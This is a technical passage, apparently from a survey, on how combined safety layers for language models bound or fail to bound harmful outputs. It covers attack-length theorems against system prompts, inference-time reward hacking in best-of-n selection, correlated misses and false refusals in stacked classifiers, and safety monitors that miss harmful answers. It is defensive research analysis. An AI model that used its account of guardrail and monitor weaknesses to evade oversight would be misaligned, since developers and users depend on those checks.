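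An attacker can change the mix of requests, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument that a system prompt offers only limited protection. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α may be tiny. If an attacker writes sentences that are typical of P₋, each one is evidence that the bad part is the author, and the model's next sentence comes increasingly from that part. Let β be the least average evidence per sentence, measured as a KL divergence. Then there is an attack of

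(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour score within ε of the bad part's score or below it. The length depends only on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/β sentences.

For models of the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, an attack of about 2.6 sentences is enough. A system prompt increases the required attack length roughly in proportion to its own length, perhaps by two or three sentences for each sentence of prompt. If the system picks the best-behaved of n drafts, the attack needs another (ln n)/β sentences, which is 0.14 for four drafts. The increase is this small because all four drafts must be bad, and the chance that at least one is good is at most four times the chance for a single draft.

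These theorems give attack lengths that are sufficient. They do not show that shorter attacks fail, so they can't certify a system prompt as safe up to some length. They also rest on strong assumptions. The bad part must exist, remain bad after any prompt, and stay distinguishable from the good part. The theorem on system prompts adds conditions on how similar the two parts are. Nobody can extract the parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Text from this copy made the original model behave badly within a few sentences, at roughly the predicted length, and a default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This is fair support for the mechanism in one small, old model. The theorems leave out a classifier that reads the request and blocks it, which is probably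 the layer an attacker would have most trouble with.

The starting rate can therefore be far above 0.1% on requests an attacker has chosen. The rate can still rise by at most a factor of 4.2 on those requests, but once the starting rate passes 24%, that limit allows any rate up to 100%.

### The total

| Layer | Assumption | Max divergence | KL divergence | Holds whatever the upstream layers do? |
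|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | – | no useful bound | no useful bound | – |
| Steering vector | each logit moves by at most 0.1 | 40 | at most 1 | only while the 0.1 limit holds |
| Watermark | bias of 2; for KL, a quarter of the probability on favoured tokens | 400 | 94 (at most 100 for any share) | yes |
| Best-of-four | – | 1.39 | at most 0.64 | yes |
| Filter with redrawing | 95% acceptance | 0.05 | 0.05 | no |

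Only the max divergences can be added. Adding the KL divergences doesn't give a valid total, even for the two small entries in that column. For example, if the filter rejects the 5% of answers that the reward model rates lowest, best-of-four and the filter together have a KL divergence of 0.81, while their separate figures add up to 0.69.

Best-of-four and the filter have a combined max divergence of 1.44. Together they can make a harmful answer at most 4/0.95 = 4.2 times as likely, so a rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.42%. This guarantee holds even if the reward model prefers harmful answers and the filter never catches one. A pharmacy could use this bound to decide whether to accept the risk.

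The watermark raises the total to 401, and steering raises it to 441. Since e^441 is about 10^192, the bound on the harm rate is far above 100% and rules nothing out. Even without steering, three watermarked tokens are enough to push the bound above 100%. To keep it below that, the watermark could contribute at most 5.5 over the whole answer, or 0.027 per token.

With 200 tokens at ε = 2 and a failure allowance of one in a million, advanced composition gives a bound of about 2,700, which is much worse than simple addition. The Rényi bound from Zhao and colleagues is tighter, because a logit bias produces a narrower range of losses than differential privacy allows in general. It lowers the watermark's total to 174, but e^174 is still about 10^75. A tighter bound could improve little on this, because large losses cancel much less than small ones. At a bias of 2, with a quarter of the probability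 on favoured tokens, each token has a loss of about +1.05 or −0.95, and the positive value occurs 71% of the time. The total for an answer averages 94 with a standard deviation of 13, so any bound that holds for nearly all answers must be near 94 or higher.

Weakening the watermark does not avoid the problem either, because a watermark is detectable only if it changes the statistics of the text. Zhao and colleagues count the favoured tokens and flag a text when the count is at least 6 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. If half the probability falls on favoured tokens at each step, a text that reaches this threshold on average needs a total KL divergence of at least 18, however long it is. The max divergence is at least as large, so the watermark makes some text at least e^18, or about 66 million, times as likely. A biased watermark that is detectable by this standard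 will therefore exceed any divergence budget small enough to limit a one-in-a-thousand harm.

### Changes upstream

The entries for best-of-four and the watermark remain valid after any change to the layers before them, because the limit of ln 4 depends only on the number of drafts and the limit on a logit bias holds for any set of logits. A developer can therefore prove both limits once and reuse them.

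The acceptance rate, by contrast, can change whenever an earlier layer changes. Suppose the developers measured the 95% on single drafts, before they introduced best-of-four. If the reward model scores every draft the filter would reject above every draft it would accept, the filter will reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of the answers it receives. The combined factor is then 4.9 instead of 4.2. If a watermark made the drafts clumsier and acceptance fell to 50%, the factor would be 8.

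An average over requests can also mislead. A filter that accepts 95% of answers overall may accept only 10% on certain topics, and there the two layers could make a harmful answer 40 times as likely. These are probably the topics where harmful answers are most common to begin with. Limiting the number of redraws, then giving a fixed refusal, would cap this increase. For example, if the system refuses after the third rejection, any other answer it serves is one of at most twelve drafts, so no answer except the refusal can become more than 12 times as likely.

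A layer with a zero in the divergence column can still interfere with other layers. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes "distortion-free" watermarks, which leave each answer's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. But a provider uses a particular key, and in one well-known scheme the same key and prompt always produce the same answer. Best-of-four then receives four identical drafts, so its selection has no effect. The account would not show this problem, because the max divergence of best-of-four is still at most ln 4.

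### The direction of the shift

A natural objection is that this account assumes an adversary where there is none. Max divergence limits how much more likely a layer could make an unwanted answer in the worst case. But developers choose reward models and filters to make such answers less likely, and a watermark is unrelated to the subject of the answer.

For best-of-n, the exact formula also shows whether selection makes harmful answers more or less likely. If the harmful 0.1% of drafts have the very highest rewards, best-of-four serves them 0.4% of the time. If they are in the middle of the ranking, the rate falls to 0.05%, and if they rank last, it falls to one in a trillion. Selection makes a rare answer more likely only if the reward model ranks it above roughly the 63rd percentile. A developer will therefore learn more from checking where known harmful answers fall in this ranking than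 from the figure of 1.39. The check covers only the harmful answers the developer thought to include, so the worst-case bound is still needed for the rest.

The reply is also strong for watermarks. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced the biased scheme, finds that the watermark does nothing when only one token is possible. When all tokens are equally likely, the paper finds no effect on perplexity, because the random choice of favoured tokens averages out. Yet in this equal-probability case, with a quarter of the vocabulary favoured, the KL divergence for a given key is 0.47 per token, practically the maximum. Most of the 94 in the account may therefore come from harmless choices between synonyms. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, human raters gave watermarked and unwatermarked texts almost identical scores for quality, 3.67 and 3.66 out of 5.

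But a watermark can do harm even if it ignores meaning. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusing token 99% of the time and a complying one 1% of the time. If a watermark with a bias of 2 favours only the complying token, the 1% becomes 6.9%. If it favours only the refusing token, the 1% becomes 0.14%. If it favours both or neither, nothing changes. When each token has an even chance of being favoured, the average over these cases is 2.3%, more than double the original rate, because a rare token's probability can rise by more than it can fall. Verma and colleagues similarly note that words typical of refusals may by chance fall outside the favoured set, and their experiments found both increases and decreases in safety.

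### Bounds on reward

Other results bound the average score of the answers, which is closer to what developers care about. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considers any reward r whose distribution under the base model has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any served distribution q and base distribution p,

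|average of r under q − average of r under p| ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(q‖p))

For best-of-four, the right-hand side is 1.13σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the actual gain is 1.03σ, so the bound is fairly tight. The bound limits losses as well as gains, and r can be any score that meets the condition, including a true measure of safety that nobody can compute. Best-of-four therefore cannot lower the average of such a score by more than 1.13 standard deviations, however bad the reward model is. The watermark's KL divergence of 94 gives a limit of 13.7 standard deviations, which is again too loose to be useful.

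Developers select by a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one. Mroueh also shows that if the proxy is off by at most e on every answer, the proxy gain and the true gain differ by at most 2e times the total variation distance, which is the largest change selection makes to the probability of any set of answers. For best-of-four this distance is at most 0.47. If the proxy improves by 1.03σ and its errors never exceed half of σ, the true reward improves by at least 0.56σ. This guarantee requires the error limit to hold for every answer. A reward model that is accurate on almost all answers may still be badly wrong about a few, and selection favors the ones it overrates.

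Verma and colleagues apply this approach to a pair of layers, a watermark followed by best-of-n. Assuming normally distributed rewards with the same variance before and after watermarking, they derive

gain over the unwatermarked model ≥ C · √(ln n) − L

where L is the average reward that the watermark costs and C depends on the spread of rewards. With the constant they use in their experiments, about 0.68σ, two drafts are enough to make up for a loss of 0.56σ. This is a more encouraging conclusion than the divergence account allows, and it is possible because the theorem concerns averages. It does not predict L, which developers have to measure for each model and watermark, and a system could recover its average reward while producing a rare harm more often than before.

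### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

The reward bounds raise the question of how many drafts a system should use. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how the true reward changes as n grows and the proxy reward keeps rising. They rank each answer by its proxy reward and call its position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to have any u, while best-of-n concentrates on high values, with density n · u^(n−1). The average true reward is then

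f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

where r(u) is the true reward of answers at position u. Their main theorem is that f either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. It may rise and then fall, and this is what they call reward hacking. It may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is stronger than what it establishes, since hacking is one possibility among four.

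A simple invented case shows how few drafts this can take. Suppose the reward model ranks 95% of answers perfectly, with a true value equal to u, but the top 5% are worthless answers that it has overrated. Then f(n) = n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1):

| Drafts | Average true value | KL divergence (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 2.93 |

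Four drafts are best, and with 14 or more, the system would do better to serve its first draft. The KL divergence rises smoothly, so it doesn't show where more drafts start to make the result worse. A divergence budget could keep n small, but someone would already have to know the right limit.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a calibration sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which f stops rising. The true scores might come from a more expensive model that is too slow for everyday use. They also consider a softer selection rule, which picks each draft with a probability proportional to e^(λ · reward), so the highest-scoring draft is the most likely to be picked but isn't certain to be. This rule still picks one of n drafts, so its max divergence is also at most ln n.

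They tested these ideas on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring answers. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, softer selection at the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more drafts. In another, they trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger one, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. The true reward, as scored by the larger model, rose and then fell in some runs. In others, the proxy conflicted with it from the start, and it was best not to select at all. The models are small and the "true" reward is itself a model's score, so the experiments are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak would lie in a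 commercial system.

A result by Huang and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues build on, shows that part of the loss is unavoidable. For any method that draws answers and scores them with an imperfect reward model, there are cases in which the average true reward falls short of an ideal policy's by at least ¼ · e · √C. Here e is the typical error of the reward model, and C measures how much more likely the ideal policy's answers are under that policy than under the language model. For e = 0.35 and C = 2, the bound is 0.12. The shortfall of ordinary best-of-n can be much larger, growing like e · √n. Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model prefers the selected answer to a single draft, approaches n/(n+1), which is 80% for four drafts and 99% for 99. Because the reward model scores these comparisons, the win rate can approach 100% while the answers get worse.

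The best n also depends on the other layers. If a new system prompt or steering vector doubled the share of overrated answers in the invented case from 5% to 10%, the best n would fall from four to three, and selection would start to do harm at seven drafts instead of 14. The max divergence of best-of-four would still provably be at most 1.39, but n would have to be recalibrated.

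## Systems built to keep a guarantee when layers are added

The account of the pharmacy's assistant added up how far each finished layer could move the answers. A designer can also set a limit on the total movement first, then build a system that cannot exceed it.

### Anchored Decoding

Large language models memorise parts of their training text. Given the opening of a famous novel, they may continue it word for word. A small model trained only on openly licensed text is unlikely to do this, but it writes worse and has less knowledge. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run one model of each kind side by side and draw each token from a blend of their probabilities. They call the large model "risky" (p_r) and the small one "safe" (p_s).

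Their guarantee is a criterion that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023, called K-near access-freeness, or K-NAF. Someone who has never had access to a book can reproduce it only by chance, so the served text should stay close to what a model without access would write. For every prompt x and every length T up to a maximum,

D( p(y₁ … y_T | x) ‖ p_s(y₁ … y_T | x) ) ≤ K

D can be any divergence, and He and colleagues mostly use KL divergence, the average log ratio. K is the divergence budget for the whole answer.

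Ideally, the system would serve the distribution closest to the risky model among all those within the budget. Finding it would mean searching through every possible text, so the method solves a small problem at each token t instead:

minimise D(p ‖ p_r) subject to D(p ‖ p_s) ≤ k_t

If the risky model's own distribution is within the limit k_t, the system uses it unchanged. Otherwise the solution is a weighted geometric mean,

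p(y) = p_s(y)^(1−β) · p_r(y)^β / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The software chooses the β between 0 and 1 at which the divergence from the safe model is exactly k_t.

By the chain rule, limits on the KL divergence of each token add up to a limit for the whole answer. The log ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the KL divergence of the whole text is the sum of the token divergences, averaged over the texts the system writes. If each token's divergence stays within its limit whatever came before, and the limits sum to at most K, the answer's divergence is also at most K. KL divergences do not add up in this way over successive layers.

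An equal share k for every token would waste most of the budget, since the two models usually agree. The method therefore saves what it does not spend:

k_t = max(0, t·k − amount spent so far − δ)

The last term, δ, is a "prefix debt" that depends on the prompt. For each word of the prompt, the system computes the log of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, and δ is the average of the five largest values. A large δ suggests that the risky model has memorised the source of the prompt. In that case, the system follows the safe model until the growing allowance is as large as δ.

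### A three-token example

In a made-up example, the budget is 1.5 for three tokens, or 0.5 per token, and there is no prefix debt. Each token has two candidates, and the percentages below are for the one that is more likely under the risky model.

| Token | Risky model | Safe model | Divergence of risky from safe | Allowance | Served | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.02 |
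| 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.98 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 99% | 1% | 4.50 | 1.29 | 43% | 1.29 |

The third token looks like memorised text, because one model gives a word a probability close to 1 and the other gives it a very low probability. Under a fixed limit of 0.5, the system would have output this word 22% of the time. Carrying over the unused part of the limit from earlier tokens raises that to 43%. With a prefix debt of 1, the first two tokens would come from the safe model alone, and the chance of outputting this word as the third would return to 22%.

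The safe model writes all three preferred words in a row 0.25% of the time, and the blend does so 20.5% of the time, which is 82 times as often. The KL budget of 1.5 allows this because it only limits an average. He and colleagues also derive a version for max divergence, which caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times the safe model's:

p(y) = min( c · p_r(y), e^(k_t) · p_s(y) )

with c chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this version serves the third word only 2.3% of the time and the whole string 1.1% of the time. That is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the safe model's rate, which is exactly what the budget allows. He and colleagues still prefer the KL version, because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, where courts look at the overall similarity of two works.

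### Tests on copyrighted novels

He and colleagues formed six pairs by combining each of three large, risky open models with each of two safe ones, of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They prompted each pair with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the real text on six measures of overlap. They summarized the results as the share of the gap between the risky and the safe model that each method closed. In all six pairs, their method kept the most fluency and factual accuracy among those that closed at least 75% of the gap.

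The abstract says that the method closes "up to 75%" of the gap, which seems to confuse this threshold with the result. The detailed figures for one pair, Llama 3.1 70B with the 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, are better than that:

| Setting | Budget K for 200 tokens | Longest copied run, in words | Fluency (1 to 5) | Supported factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | – | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9% |
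| k = 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 24% |
| k = 1.5 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 48% |
| k = 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 53% |
| k = 15 | 3,000 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Risky model alone | – | 10.7 | 4.0 | 52% |

At k = 1.5 the method closes more than 99% of the gap, and at k = 5 it closes about 80%. A system prompt telling the risky model not to reproduce protected text shortened the longest run only from 10.7 to 10.0 words.

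For this pair, generation was only 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone, because the second model is so small. In the other five pairs, the two models divide text into tokens differently, so they need a version that works byte by byte. In a separate speed test, that version was 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte.

A tight budget can make the answers less truthful. When He and colleagues asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the system gave her birthplace as Los Angeles with a budget of k = 0.5 and, correctly, as Seoul with k = 1. The method treats rare facts much as it treats memorised passages, because the large model can produce them and the small one can't. As the researchers raised the budget, accuracy recovered most slowly for little-known people.

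### What the budget rules out

A budget of 300 can be useful here, even though a total of 441 ruled nothing out in the pharmacy account, because a long, specific text is extremely unlikely under the safe model. If the safe model gives the tokens of a 200-token passage a geometric mean probability of 5%, the whole passage has a probability of about e^−599. Under the max-divergence version with K = 300, the system's probability of writing it is at most e^−299, which is effectively zero.

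The KL version gives a much weaker guarantee. With the same numbers, it allows the system to reproduce the passage about half the time. The near-absence of copying at k = 1.5 is therefore an experimental finding about these novels and models, which the theorem does not guarantee.

Neither version protects much against harms that fit into a few words. A dangerous instruction of 20 tokens, at the same 5% per token, uses about 60 of the 300. Once the system had accumulated that much, it could give the instruction as readily as the risky model does. The method also passes on much of the risky model's ability, with no means of separating useful skills from harmful ones. In tests by He and colleagues on a set of programming problems, the safe model solved 1.8%, the risky model 50.6%, and the blend at k = 1.5 48.8%.

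"Safe" also refers only to copyright. Both safe models are base models without instruction tuning, so nobody has trained them to refuse harmful requests. They are imperfect even on copyright, because famous quotations also appear in openly licensed blog posts. He and colleagues say that their guarantee is not a legal certificate and does not cover protected text that a user pastes into the prompt. They suggest using other reference models for other purposes, such as privacy or compliance with a safety policy. A developer would then need a reference model that behaves well for that purpose and a budget small enough to exclude short harmful answers. A budget that small may also remove most of the large model's abilities.

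### Adding best-of-four

He et al. leave combinations with methods that act after generation to future work. For the max-divergence version with best-of-four, selection adds at most ln 4 to the divergence, so by the triangle inequality the served distribution stays within K + ln 4 of the safe model. In the three-token example, this limits the probability of the memorised string to 4.5%. The actual probability is 4.4% if the reward model ranks that string first.

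With the KL version, the divergence can exceed the corresponding sum. Best-of-four has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 from the distribution it selects from, which brings the sum to 2.14. But if the reward model prefers the memorised string, best-of-four raises that string's rate from 20.5% to 60%, and the KL divergence from the safe model is then at least 2.9. A valid upper bound is 4K + 2.11, because selection makes no answer more than four times as likely. For K = 300 this is about 1,200, compared with 301.4 for the max-divergence version.

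The blend limits the distance from the safe model however the risky model has been changed, so a developer could steer or watermark the risky model before the blend and keep the guarantee. The limit might then weaken the watermark in places. If the developer instead applied the same watermark after the blend, with the pharmacy's bias of 2, it could add as much as 400 to the distance over 200 tokens. The software from He et al. applies temperature and similar settings to both models first and enforces the limit last, so its guarantee is relative to the safe model with those settings.

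### Least-privilege models

Other researchers avoid divergences and try to build restrictions that combine predictably. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a program only the access it needs. They argue that the usual stack of prompts, filters and rules cannot follow this principle. Each rule may make sense alone, but adding or tightening one can change behaviour in "non-monotone and hard-to-predict ways", and no setting of the stack is clearly more restrictive than another.

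They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment, and the claim is true only of some stacks. For example, if the system generates a new draft after each rejection, making a filter stricter raises the harmful share of served answers when the only extra drafts it rejects are good ones. But if the system answers every rejection with a fixed refusal, adding a filter can only replace answers with refusals, so it makes no harmful answer more likely.

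Their alternative restricts the computation inside the network. A network layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix as a sum of simple terms in a fixed order,

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

where each b is a column and each a is a row. The privilege level g is the number of terms the system uses. Every output of the matrix is a combination of the columns b₁ to b_g, so lowering g can only shrink the set of possible outputs. Simply cutting terms from an ordinary model wrecks its language, so the researchers fine-tune it at full privilege and at a randomly chosen lower level in every training step.

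The nesting is a mathematical fact about what the matrix can output. It does not imply that the model answers fewer questions correctly at a lower privilege level, and Rauba and colleagues say only that they "generally expect" accuracy to fall. In their tests, on models of 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters, accuracy mostly fell as privilege decreased, first on hard problems. On one string-matching task, the accuracy of Pythia-1B dropped from nearly 100% to 76% at the lowest level. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they also found settings that lowered accuracy in chemistry with little effect on other subjects.

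Another of their experiments compared this restriction with a prompt that told the model to write a poem about the moon instead of answering a question. With this prompt, the model's accuracy at high privilege fell to near chance, but a simple classifier trained on its activations could still recover the right answer. At low privilege the classifier failed too. Lowering the privilege therefore seems to have removed an ability that the prompt only hid, at least as far as that classifier could detect. Rauba and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or persistent prompting might bring suppressed abilities back.

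### Capability-gated models

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) replaces the single privilege level with many separate ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, it controls 84 matrices, each with ten levels. A profile sets a level for each matrix, and each user gets a profile that withholds certain subjects.

A user restricted by two profiles gets the lower of their two levels at each matrix. If one profile sets two matrices to levels 3 and 10, and another sets them to 10 and 4, the combination is 3 and 4. The developer can apply the profiles in either order and get the same result.

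Their security theorem assumes that lowering levels never raises accuracy on the withheld subject. The combined profile then cannot be more accurate on that subject than either profile alone. If one restriction reduces a user's accuracy to near chance, further restrictions cannot raise it. The proof takes two lines and extends to small violations of the assumption. If combining profiles can raise accuracy by at most ξ, the guarantee weakens by at most ξ.

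The theorem does not cover users who share their answers. A user whose profile withholds biology can ask for biology answers from a user whose profile withholds only chemistry. A guarantee against such a group therefore has to hold for a profile with the higher of the two users' levels at each matrix, and the guarantees for the individual users do not imply this.

Vanagas and colleagues prove that no informative bound exists for useful subjects. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to a question by a margin of 1, and each of two profiles reduces this margin by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still answers correctly. Both together leave a margin of −0.2, so it answers incorrectly. If every question is like this, neither profile alone lowers accuracy, but together they reduce it to zero, even though their effects on the margin add up exactly.

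The two halves of the paper's title, *Security Composes, Utility Does Not*, partly describe the same effect. Under the theorem's assumption, adding a restriction can only reduce accuracy on any subject. This reduction is desirable when the subject is dangerous, but it also makes the model less helpful on useful subjects.

Vanagas and colleagues tested the withheld subjects with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They searched for profiles on one half of the questions and measured them once on the other half. On the second half, the combined results for Qwen3-1.7B were, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

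| Profile | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Unrelated subjects | Perplexity compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.09 times |
| Withholds chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 times |
| Both | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 times |

The unrelated subjects were philosophy, history, law and economics. The model did worse on both hazardous subjects under the combination, as the theorem predicts. The theorem's assumption does not always hold, since 383 of 2,016 measured changes from lowering a single matrix raised accuracy, by up to 4.3 points. But the proof relies on it only where profiles combine. In those cases, no combination restored more than 2.4 points of accuracy on the second half of the questions, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

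The restrictions were weak. The full model scored 40.1 points above chance on hazardous biology, and the profile meant to withhold biology removed only 3.8 of those points. It lowered the chemistry score by slightly more. The cyber profile had no effect on the second half of the questions. So the theorem preserves near-chance accuracy, which none of these profiles reached. Selection had also made the profiles look more effective than they were, since the chemistry profile removed 16 points on the questions used for the search but only 5.3 on the second half.

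The evidence on utility is stronger. The researchers allowed perplexity, their proxy for fluency, to reach at most 1.10 times that of the full model. In 24 runs on Qwen3-1.7B, every combination of separately chosen profiles exceeded this limit. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single profile changed accuracy on the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but three together lowered it by 17.1 points. Testing accuracy under each profile alone would not have revealed this loss, although each of the three exceeded the perplexity limit on its own.

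### Contracts between layers

A third approach, which engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning, is to allow layers to differ but specify what each needs from the one before. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. Each layer has a contract stating the probability that it delivers its guarantee if its assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee must imply the next layer's assumption.

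Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms, check on the residents and not disturb anyone's rest. A user layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules, and might reject a visit during rest hours. An operational layer compares the plan with the current state of the building, and might block entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer monitors the robot's movement as it acts, such as its speed and distance from people.

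Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary because the information for each check arrives at a different time. For example, nobody can tell from the instructions alone whether a corridor will be blocked. A single component could run all three checks as the information arrives, but Bensalem and colleagues would still count it as a three-layer design. That makes their claim hard to refute, although their advice to check each property as soon as it can be checked seems sound.

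If U, O and F stand for the events that the three layers meet their guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives

P(safe) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O)

The conditional probabilities matter, because an operational layer tested on sound plans may do worse on the plans it actually receives. When only the separate probabilities are known, a weaker bound still holds, whatever the dependence between layers:

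P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

With 99% for each layer, the bound guarantees at least 97%. With 90% it guarantees 70%, and with 60% it guarantees nothing. The bound also weakens over repeated tasks. For 20 tasks at 97% each, it guarantees only a 40% chance that all go safely.

This position paper doesn't test the architecture. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents averaged 68.4% for the content of their answers and 30.4% for their behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues say these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. Poor behaviour scores could also come from weak models or weak guardrails.

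In the pharmacy's stack, the filter with redrawing assumes a 95% acceptance rate that no earlier layer guarantees. Writing the contracts down here too would have revealed the gap before anyone combined the layers.

Developers still have to establish the probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a layer fails at most once in a thousand uses, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, under the conditions of real use. These requirements are hard to meet because an agent's successive actions depend on one another and conditions change after release. Bensalem and colleagues list both problems as open.

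## Error rates of safety classifiers in series

A safety classifier either blocks an answer or lets it through, so its mistakes are easy to count, but the error rate of a whole stack is harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports how well the model resists jailbreaks without the production classifiers, and notes that this measures only one layer of the safety stack. Calculating an error rate for the whole stack requires combining separate figures, and the result depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases.

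### Joint error rates

Suppose two classifiers check every answer, either one can block it, and each misses 10% of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful answers, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, and classifiers that miss exactly the same answers jointly miss 10%. At 5.5%, the second classifier misses 55% of the harmful answers that the first lets through, although it misses only 10% of harmful answers overall. If the correlation hasn't been measured, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

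Overlap has the opposite effect on false refusals and lowers their combined rate, because any one filter can refuse a harmless request. Three filters that each refuse 2% of harmless requests have a combined rate of 2% if they all refuse the same requests, 5.9% if they are independent, and 6% if no two ever refuse the same request. Filters that refuse the same harmless requests may not miss the same harmful answers, so a developer has to measure both kinds of overlap.

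Some systems use a cascade instead. The first classifier passes suspicious cases to the second, and the system blocks an answer only if both flag it. A single miss then lets a harmful answer through. For two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful answers and flag 2% of harmless requests, the joint rates are:

| Rule | Error | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Same cases | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
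| Either can block | Harmful answers missed | 1% | 5.5% | 10% | 0–10% |
| Either can block | Harmless requests refused | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2% | 2–4% |
| Both must flag | Harmful answers missed | 19% | 14.5% | 10% | 10–20% |
| Both must flag | Harmless requests refused | 0.04% | 1.0% | 2% | 0–2% |

The second stage of a cascade checks only what the first stage flags, so the first stage must miss very little. Developers can make it sensitive, because a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

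### How strongly misses correlate

Classifiers may miss the same cases because they share training data or a base model, or because some inputs are hard for any classifier. Research on language models in general supports all three explanations to some degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture, so upgrading every classifier in a stack may not stop them from missing the same cases. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) likewise found that more skilled code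 monitors agreed more, and that mixing model families brought no detectable benefit.

Models from different suppliers can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes, but does not separate their effects.

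Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2

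*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten models that judged which of two answers was better. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the errors they shared. The formula behind that estimate applies to averaged votes, so it doesn't give the miss rate of a stack in which any layer can block. Kohli's count of unanimous errors comes closer to that rate. Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

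Evidence on actual safety monitors is thinner and more mixed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs of monitors on 344 requests that the model under test could be made to answer. Two guard models (language models trained or prompted to act as safety classifiers), WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each flagged 1% of harmless requests at their usual thresholds. Together they flagged 1.8% of harmless requests and missed 108 of the 344. With both thresholds loosened so that the pair flagged only 1% of harmless requests, it missed 163. Part of the apparent benefit of adding a second monitor therefore came from flagging more requests overall.

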